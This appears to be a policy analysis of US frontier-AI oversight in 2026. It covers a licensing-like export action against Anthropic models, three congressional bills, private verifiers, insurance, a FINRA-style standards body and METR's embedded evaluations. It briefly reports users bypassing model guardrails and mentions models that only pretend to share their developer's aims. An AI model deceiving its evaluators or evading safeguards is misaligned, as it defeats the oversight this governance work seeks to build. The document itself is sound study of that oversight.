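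The White House has set up its own task force on superintelligence. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). So the most senior American official now overseeing AI safety is an intelligence chief whom the president can dismiss at will and whose agencies are also customers of these developers.

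### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

The department did this with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. Researchers had found that users could get around the safety guardrails on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls the letter the first direct use of American export controls on an AI model's weights, the numbers a company sets by training it. Export rules can also cover giving controlled technology to foreigners inside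 the United States. A company that serves a model over the internet can't easily tell who all its users are, which is probably why Americans lost access to the models as well.

The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order had disclaimed licensing, but within a month it had led to something close to a licensing system.

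Supporters of executive control can fairly cite this episode. The safety problem was real, and the government dealt with it in days, without a new law or a commission vote. A regulator that had to publish a proposed rule for comment would still have been collecting comments when the models returned.

But the same officials decided what the problem was, how serious it was and when Anthropic had solved it. American export control law exempts these decisions from most of the court review that government agencies usually face, so Anthropic had few ways to challenge the letter. The administration had also clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Nothing shows that this dispute influenced the letter, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because no independent body examined the evidence and published a view. In November, The Information reported that the government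 was still withholding information on how its AI testing framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The lack of explanation matters just as much for the decision to let the models return. Users had to trust that Anthropic had fixed the guardrails and that someone had checked the fix against a standard. A government that can stop a release with a letter can also lift the restriction because the company has pleased it, and the public would see the same short announcement as if the company had met a standard.

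### Three bills and one department

Members of Congress want to replace these improvised arrangements with a statute. On 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies" and for compulsory independent audits (letter published by ARI, 2026). Giving this job to the government does not settle which part of the government should do it. The three main bills would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim and colleagues.

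| Bill | Who would examine the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Private verifiers licensed by the government | In the July version, suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Private verifiers | Withhold the approval that a developer needs before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and issue emergency orders to halt a model |

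Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department limits how independent any of these bills can make it. The Senate confirms the Commerce Secretary, but the job also covers trade, patents, the census and the weather service, so senators rarely judge a nominee on knowledge of AI. The department exists largely to promote American business. The president can dismiss the Secretary at will, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress may be unable to protect lower-ranking officials from removal.

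### The FRONTIER Act's under secretary

In the version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) introduced in July, lawmakers wrote the regulator's duties with care but gave little thought to the regulator. One line of the bill's definitions provided for an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary "shall" appoint. The under secretary would have written the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, licensed the private verifiers and received reports of serious incidents. The main regulations were due within 180 days.

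The president nominates every existing under secretary of commerce, and the Senate confirms them. This under secretary would have needed neither step, and the text set no term or grounds for removal. Under the usual American rule, whoever appoints an official can also dismiss them unless a law says otherwise, so the Secretary could have dismissed the under secretary at will.

The omission may have been a drafting accident. A June draft gave most of these duties to CAISI, under a director appointed by the Secretary, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It also authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The July text replaced the director with an under secretary and dropped CAISI, the hiring powers and all the funding except a limited right to charge fees. The under secretary would have had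 six months to write the rules, with no office or budget, and so would have depended heavily on whatever staff the Secretary chose to lend.

Congress could easily add Senate confirmation, but it can leave confirmation out only if it accepts a regulator who takes orders from the Secretary. Congress may let a department head appoint only "inferior" officers, and the Supreme Court generally treats officers as inferior if Senate-confirmed superiors direct and supervise their work. In 2025 the Court upheld the health secretary's power to appoint a panel of experts on preventive medicine, partly because he could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations.

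The July text made that subordination explicit for the strongest power in the bill. Only the Secretary could issue an emergency order, after consulting the under secretary but without needing the under secretary's agreement. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how it would have worked:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order can then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company, for up to 45 days.
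2. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
5. Congress receives every order and a report twice a year.

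A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for about four and a half months before anyone had to review the evidence again. Anthropic would have been much better off under these rules than it was in June, because it could have made the Secretary defend the decision before a judge. The bill also bars other federal officials from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a department that wanted to avoid the hearing could give a different reason, such as export control, and the clause would not protect the developer.

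These safeguards all address a Secretary who acts too readily, and do much less about one who never acts, for example because the developer is a political ally. Congress would receive each order, so it would receive nothing if the Secretary issued none. The only record would be a warning from a private verifier, who would be required to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The under secretary could also raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law, but could not lower them. A regulator close to the industry could therefore exempt more companies, while a stricter successor could not extend the law to a smaller company whose model turned out to be dangerous.

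State attorneys general could have made up for some of this. Most of them are elected, so neither the president nor the Secretary can dismiss them. Representative Lori Trahan's office said that, because the June draft shared enforcement with them, the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The July text kept shared enforcement but let the federal Attorney General pause a state's suit by suing over the same violations. It also barred states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and that its former co-sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it. Leaving those laws in force may do more for independent oversight than a confirmation vote would, because it keeps some regulators whom nobody in Washington appoints.

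### Approval before release, and evaluators inside the companies

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

If developers need a license to release a model, a vacancy at the regulator could hold up their next product, which gives them a reason to lobby for a working regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, a vacancy would leave every model on sale, which a developer might welcome. Licensing also gives developers a reason to lobby for a friendly regulator, because whoever controls approval could delay one company and speed up another. A delay of a few weeks matters a great deal when new models appear every few months.

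The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other two and is the only one of the three with support from both parties. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and called the proposal a floor that states could build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

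The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The advantage of an evaluator on the public payroll is that the company can't drop her for reporting a fault. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could probably assess them faster and more independently than a private industry that doesn't exist yet.

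Because there are so few companies, an evaluator is also more likely to grow close to the one she examines or hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators would help, though some expertise would be lost. Evaluators would still face political pressure, because the department that employs them can reassign them or hold back their reports. Reports would be harder to hold back if they went to Congress and the Secretary at the same time, and congressional staff with security clearances could read the secret parts.

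The draft's timetable is another weakness. The Secretary would get the emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the standards and most other rules would start in the summer of 2028, about half a year before the next president takes office. For the first 18 months, the Secretary could halt a model but would have few of the routine tests needed to decide when to do so.

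### One official or a commission

None of the three bills would create an independent commission. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department's head would need Senate confirmation and would deal only with AI, both improvements on the Commerce Department. The president could still dismiss that person at will.

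In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed a five-member commission to regulate large technology platforms, with no more than three members from the same party. Anyone proposing the same design for AI would have to answer three objections from those who prefer a single official under the president.

Speed is the best argument for putting one official in charge instead of a commission. If a model starts hacking into power companies on a Saturday night, one official can order the developer to shut it down, while five commissioners first have to be reached and persuaded. But very few of a regulator's decisions are that urgent. Writing safety standards, licensing verifiers and deciding whether a company has broken the rules all take months, whether one official or a commission does them. For emergencies, Congress could let a commission's chair issue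 an order alone and make it lapse after a week or two unless a majority agreed.

The need for secrecy is a weaker argument against a commission than it seems. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon requires classified information. American law normally requires commissions to meet in public, but it makes exceptions for national security, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has handled secrets about reactors and nuclear material for half a century.

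Supporters of executive control also argue that decisions this important should be made by someone voters can punish. They have a point, since a commission that halted a popular product or let a dangerous one through could spread the blame among its members. But voters need to know what the executive did and why before they can hold it accountable, and the government explained little about the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. An executive that claims to be accountable should at least publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details.

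A commission would help here even though the president could probably dismiss its members at will. A commissioner from the other party would see the evidence and could publish a dissent. The president could fire her for it, but the dismissal would be public, whereas a Secretary can overrule a subordinate in private. However, dismissals can leave a commission without a quorum, as happened at the Federal Election Commission. An office led by a single regulator can normally keep running under an acting head.

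The EU has less excuse for leaving things as they are, because its courts have not forbidden independent regulators and require them for data protection. The Commission could give the head of the AI Office a fixed term and publish its reasons whenever it decides not to act on an alert from the scientific panel, and it could probably do both without amending the AI Act.

In Washington, Democrats will control Congress from January, and a Republican president will fill any office they create. They therefore have a strong reason to insist on Senate confirmation, which would let them reject a nominee too close to the companies or the White House. But Trump would have to sign the bill, and he has little reason to accept a regulator his opponents can block. Of the three versions of the FRONTIER Act, only the one that let the Secretary alone make the choice had a Republican lead sponsor.

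## Licensed private verifiers and an industry standards body

Two of the three main AI bills in Congress, the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, would have private *independent verification organizations* (IVOs) examine frontier developers, according to Hashim and colleagues. In the version of FRONTIER introduced in July, the government licenses an IVO, but the company under examination hires it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed that a single private standards body oversee the whole industry.

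### How an IVO would work

Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the procedure in full:

1. The government defines the outcome. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains.
2. An organization applies for a licence with a plan that describes its tests, its procedure for getting faults corrected and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary of commerce for AI security must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
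3. Each "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, hires a licensed IVO. It must give the IVO access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
4. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any faults, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer also publishes a redacted copy of the report.
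5. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, and must revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence, seriously departs from its plan or verifies models whose risks remain too high.

Weighing benefits against risks gives verifiers a lot of discretion. An IVO that expects a model to speed up medical research could accept a considerable chance of disaster, and two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A developer could therefore get a favourable report from an honest IVO if that IVO was optimistic enough.

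The rules on losing a licence are better because they protect honest reporting. An IVO that reports a fault and recommends an adequate fix keeps its licence even if the developer ignores the advice, though it could still lose the developer as a client.

The July text doesn't itself require a developer to make the fixes an IVO recommends, although the under secretary could do so by regulation. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, wants the government to have more ways of making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The definition of a very large developer also leaves a gap, because a start-up that hadn't yet earned anything would not need an IVO even if it had spent far more than $10 billion.

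The start date is also a weakness. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. The under secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary alone would choose, could therefore keep the system from starting by licensing nobody.

### The case for private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The government would set objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways to meet them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, favours a version called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

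Supporters of private verifiers argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that a rule written today may not fit next year's models. A private verifier can pay its staff more than a government office can and change its tests without waiting for a new regulation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explaining the bill's June draft, called private organizations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". King expects former AI company engineers, people from the insurance industry and experts from the world's AI safety institutes to set up IVOs.

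Competition is the weaker part of the argument. King is right that no developer would want an IVO known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charged more, but a developer may not want a thorough one either, since thorough work takes time and costs money. In most markets, competition improves products because buyers want good ones. Here the developer buys the assessment, and the people who need it to be accurate have no say in the purchase. The licensing office is the main party with a reason to insist on rigour.

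Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says IVOs would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". But an IVO could do careless work for years before a disaster exposed it. The July text partly addresses this by letting the under secretary revoke a licence before a disaster happens. There might be only two or three IVOs, though, and revoking one licence could leave some developers with nobody qualified to examine them. American regulators have had a similar problem with accounting firms since 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed and left only four large ones.

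### Who hires, pays and dismisses

FRONTIER's July text also gives private auditors a lighter job. Every "large" developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire an auditor each year to check whether it was following its own published safety framework. A very large developer would need both an auditor and an IVO.

| | IVO | Compliance auditor |
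|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Licence from the under secretary | None, but the auditor must have relevant expertise |
| Who picks and pays | The developer | The developer |
| Conflicts of interest | The IVO must be independent of the AI industry, and the under secretary writes the detailed rules | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the results |
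| Who can end the work | The developer, by switching, or the under secretary, by revoking the licence | The developer |
| Who receives the report first | The developer and the under secretary, at the same time | The developer |

The rules for compliance auditors wouldn't stop a developer from rewarding leniency. The developer couldn't pay a bonus for a clean report, but it could replace a strict auditor the following year.

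The text requires IVOs to be independent from "the artificial intelligence industry" but doesn't explain how an organization can be independent from an industry that may provide all its income. The under secretary would have to decide how much of an IVO's revenue can come from one developer, and how long people must wait after leaving an AI company before they can work for an IVO. A long wait would exclude many of the engineers King hopes to attract.

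The text also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. People could sue an IVO only over a death or serious injury that its wilful misconduct caused, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Few organizations would risk examining a product that could cause billions of dollars in damage if they had no protection from lawsuits. But this much protection leaves an IVO with little to lose from a careless report except its licence and reputation.

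The bill would add one outside check by requiring the Comptroller General, the well-protected head of the GAO, to report to Congress every year on how independent IVOs are and how to make them more so. The Comptroller General has no clients, and so could tell Congress about problems without risking the loss of business.

State measures have mostly offered companies help in court in exchange for verification. Connecticut's AI law, passed in spring 2026, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certified companies would have an easier time in court but could still lose. California's SB 813, which failed this year, would have gone further by shielding developers from tort claims if they met the standards of a private body that the state's attorney general had accredited. AI Frontiers says developers would typically choose and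 pay the verifier under both measures, as under FRONTIER.

Legal benefits make a lenient verifier more valuable to developers. Under FRONTIER, a favorable report spares the developer some work and bad publicity. Under SB 813, victims could have lost their claims because of a certificate the defendant had paid for. Connecticut's version is safer because a court can still hold a certified company responsible.

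Developers would also have a lot to gain from a favourable report under the MONITOR Act, since they would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues do not report who would choose or pay the IVOs under the bill. Its sponsor, Schiff (2026), wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require "truly independent monitors" inside every AI company. A monitor whom the developer could replace just before a launch would hardly be independent, so the rules on dismissal will matter at least as much as those on hiring.

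Illinois does not need to wait for Congress. It is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has told a state commission to study independent verification organizations (IVOs).

### Taking the choice away from the developer

AI Frontiers objects that an IVO, like other auditors, has a financial reason to please the client that selects and pays it.

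FRONTIER deals with part of this problem. Because an IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time, the developer can't suppress a bad report. But the developer could study each IVO's methods beforehand and hire the most lenient, or switch after a bad report. The July text's rules on IVOs don't forbid switching, though the under secretary could respond to a suspicious switch by ordering an extra assessment.

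The most direct remedy is for the regulator to assign IVOs, preferably by lottery. Random assignment was one of several reforms that together made factory audits in Gujarat much more honest. A frontier developer is harder to audit than factory emissions, so an IVO would need an assignment of perhaps three years. Companies would also worry about sharing secrets with an IVO they didn't choose, so the regulator could let them reject a candidate for a stated reason, such as a contract with a competitor. But a lottery requires several qualified IVOs, and at first there may be only one.

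Pooled fees would stop a developer from withholding payment from its IVO. Each developer would pay a levy into a common fund, and the regulator would pay the IVOs from it. As with Gujarat's central fund, the arrangement would achieve little if developers still chose their IVOs.

Compulsory rotation would be easier to get through Congress, since developers would still choose their own IVOs. An IVO that has to leave after three years has fewer future fees to protect. But Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and it didn't stop false reports. With so few frontier developers, an IVO leaving one would also probably hope to work for another, and a reputation for leniency would help it get hired.

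Developers should at least need the regulator's consent to drop an IVO before its contract ends. The under secretary could probably add that rule using the power the bill gives her or him to regulate conflicts of interest. Assigning IVOs by regulation would be harder because, under the July text, the developer hires its own.

### Insurance instead of a referee

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, which would pay people harmed by a developer's models. Developers could still choose their insurers, but a lenient insurer would lose its own money. An insurer that charged $5 million a year for a policy with expected claims of $20 million a year would lose an average of $15 million a year. Insurers would have good reason to examine a developer's safety carefully, charge reckless companies more and refuse to cover the worst ones.

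This is a good argument when insurers can afford to pay for the harm. FRONTIER's definition of a catastrophe starts at just over $1 billion in property damage, and large insurers can pay claims of that size. The argument is much weaker for the worst risks, because an insurer can't lose more than it has.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, and that its insurer would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $20 million. A safety measure that halved the risk would save society an average of $250 million a year and the insurer $10 million. If the measure cost $50 million a year, the insurer could not offer the developer a large enough discount to justify it.

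Real policies would probably widen the gap, since they usually cap claims at far less than the insurer's total capital. Insurers also have almost no past AI disasters on which to base prices, and a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. In late 2025, some American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. If a catastrophe killed most people, few would be left to file claims.

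Nuclear power is the best precedent for insuring against very large losses. American law requires the owner of a large nuclear plant to buy $500 million of private insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, all the owners have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any damage above that. Owners therefore have a financial interest in one another's safety. But the law also caps what they can owe, and a public regulator still licenses reactors.

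A system of AI insurance would also need laws that make developers liable for harm. The SAFE AI Act would hold them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give insurers something to cover. SB 813's liability shield would have left insurers less to cover. Insurance seems more useful alongside verification than in place of it. An insurer responsible for the first few billion dollars of damage would want an accurate assessment, and might pay for a second one if it distrusted the developer's IVO.

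### Hassabis's proposal and the FINRA model

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body, as Nguyen and colleagues recount for the Council on Foreign Relations. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under SEC supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

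Brokerage firms elect seven of FINRA's governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. The board fills the other seats, and public governors must outnumber industry governors. Governors serve three-year terms, and the SEC can remove one for serious misconduct after a hearing. Most of FINRA's money comes from the firms it oversees.

The main advantage of a single body over competing IVOs is that companies can't switch to a different overseer. A brokerage firm that dislikes FINRA's inspectors, for example, can't replace them with another organization's. The public majority on FINRA's board is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because industry governors sit on the board that chooses the public ones. Nguyen and colleagues also mention a concern about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change and the board gradually loses sight of public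 priorities.

FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of any one of them. If the five or so frontier developers split an AI body's budget equally, any developer that left during the voluntary phase would reduce that budget by about a fifth. Five companies could also agree on standards that suited their existing methods and were expensive for a newcomer to meet.

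The compulsory phase might raise a constitutional problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to use that power without government review. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would probably need a public agency to review its decisions.

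### The critique and the White House's response

Nguyen and colleagues think a body inspired by FINRA could work, but that whether it survives its first crisis will depend on its design. Some difficulties have no equivalent in finance. A test that reveals how a model could help build a biological weapon produces dangerous information, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Allied governments may not trust an American body funded by American companies. Researchers also have not settled on a way to measure what these models can do, so Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's ongoing safety processes instead of one version of a model.

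They would also divide the work according to who pays for it:

- **Standards:** no money from AI companies should influence the definitions of "safe" and "tested".
- **Testing tools:** the companies would pay for shared tools, for example through the engineering group MLCommons.
- **Evaluations:** public-interest institutions would carry them out. For example, RAND, which has long experience of classified research, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

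Developers would commit funding and access in the same agreement for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

Keeping industry money out of standard-setting is sensible, because whoever defines a safe model largely decides which models pass. But the plan is less clear about who would appoint the people writing the definitions. Nguyen and colleagues want a small coalition of research and civil society groups to draft the design with the companies and the government. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organizations, but somebody still has to choose the groups. Money from outside the industry also has to come from a legislature, which can cut it, or from donors, some of whom may own shares in AI companies.

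Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An industry-funded body might appeal to the administration, which had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). But the White House task force's year-end deadline for hiring outside auditors suggests an approach closer to using unlicensed IVOs.

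## Evaluators chosen by the AI companies

Frontier developers already let outsiders examine them, although no federal law requires them to and the outsiders need no licence. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each invited *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's evaluators have received much less access than that. Both companies chose the evaluators and decide what they may see.

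### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. The first team came from METR.

Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators will therefore see this information and publish their conclusions about the risks. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian reporter Сизов (2026),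 in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quoted the main terms on publication:

- METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them.
- Anthropic can make METR remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture.
- METR can describe these redactions publicly and say whether it finds them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide.

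EconoTimes adds that Anthropic itself decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories. METR's right to object in public makes that power harder to abuse. But if METR and Anthropic disagree about a redaction, readers cannot tell who is right.

Anthropic also set two tests for choosing evaluators. Evaluators must have expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They must also be independent, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The tests don't cover friendships or the hope of a later job at Anthropic. They may also be hard to apply to the company's other choices, such as Accenture, a consultancy that earns money by helping its clients use Anthropic's models.

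### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Both see a company's ordinary work over a long period, while a visitor mostly sees what the company has prepared.

The examiner and METR have very different powers, though. A government employs the examiner, so a bank can't dismiss her, and her agency can order the bank to fix a problem. METR evaluates Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation and can't order it to do anything. A bank can change its charter to escape a strict regulator, but that takes far more effort than it would take Anthropic to end a voluntary arrangement.

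METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over American bank examiners, whose ratings are confidential. But METR depends on publication for nearly all its influence, so redactions limit it more than they would limit an examiner, who can act on evidence the public never sees.

Anthropic appears to accept that governments should be involved. According to EconoTimes, it aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

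### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

On 5 November, METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The speedup matters because a developer whose models build their successors could advance faster than anyone can check. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time employees inside the company, who held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers.

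Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

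METR's evidence on how much research has sped up included a score that combines many benchmarks. In its main analysis, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public figures therefore can't show whether research has sped up a little or a lot. METR settled on an estimate of about two times partly because of evidence it could not publish.

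According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

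Anthropic's reason is plausible. If METR had published which methods were speeding up research, competitors could have copied them, which might have sped up a race that Amodei wants to slow down. But withholding the methods also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to share.

The November assessment isn't a fair test of the October terms, because METR did it under terms that let Anthropic redact "any non-public information". The October agreement limits redactions to fixed categories, but a company can still withhold a lot of useful evidence under a category as broad as model architecture. The next assessment will show more about how narrow the new terms are.

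The subject probably made a difference too, because the speed of a company's research is closer to its trade secrets than the behaviour of its agents is. Earlier in the year METR had studied the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from cases it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

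### Has METR contradicted Anthropic?

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's work. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence did not support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It found problems with a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, including one missing answer that the company had counted as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since.

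In November, METR also questioned Anthropic's next risk report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without an evaluator inside the company, the public would not have learned of this difference.

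The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at which faster research should serve as an early warning. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote more bluntly that the company seemed to have crossed it already, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

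These reviews show that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic by criticizing its evidence and wording. They are weaker evidence that METR would contradict Anthropic on a decision worth billions of dollars, since both times it agreed that the risk was low. METR's main finding in November wasn't clearly against Anthropic's interests either, because its estimate supported Amodei's September warning that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A harder test would come if METR judged a model too dangerous just before Anthropic planned to release it.

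### METR's social ties, staff and money

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR could not check the company. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but most of the objections don't depend on those terms.

The first and strongest objection concerns METR's social ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at these companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would require many of these staff to step aside, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. Someone who refuses a company's money can still find it hard to accuse a friend there of carelessness, and as Bazerman and colleagues argued about auditors,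 she may not notice that the friendship affects her judgment.

METR is also small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic. The November assessment took roughly half a year of one person's working time, spread over several people. That was enough to study one question in depth, but a team of six can't follow everything a company of Anthropic's size does. It has to choose what to look at, and probably needs Anthropic's employees to tell it where the problems are.

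Some of the claims about money can be checked against METR's own statements:

- **Payment:** METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny.
- **Free use of models:** Gyges points out that METR accepts *tokens*, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and that these are worth a lot of money. METR confirms that AI companies have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In the November assessment it used them mostly to analyse data.
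- **Donors:** Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute, which got the money from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

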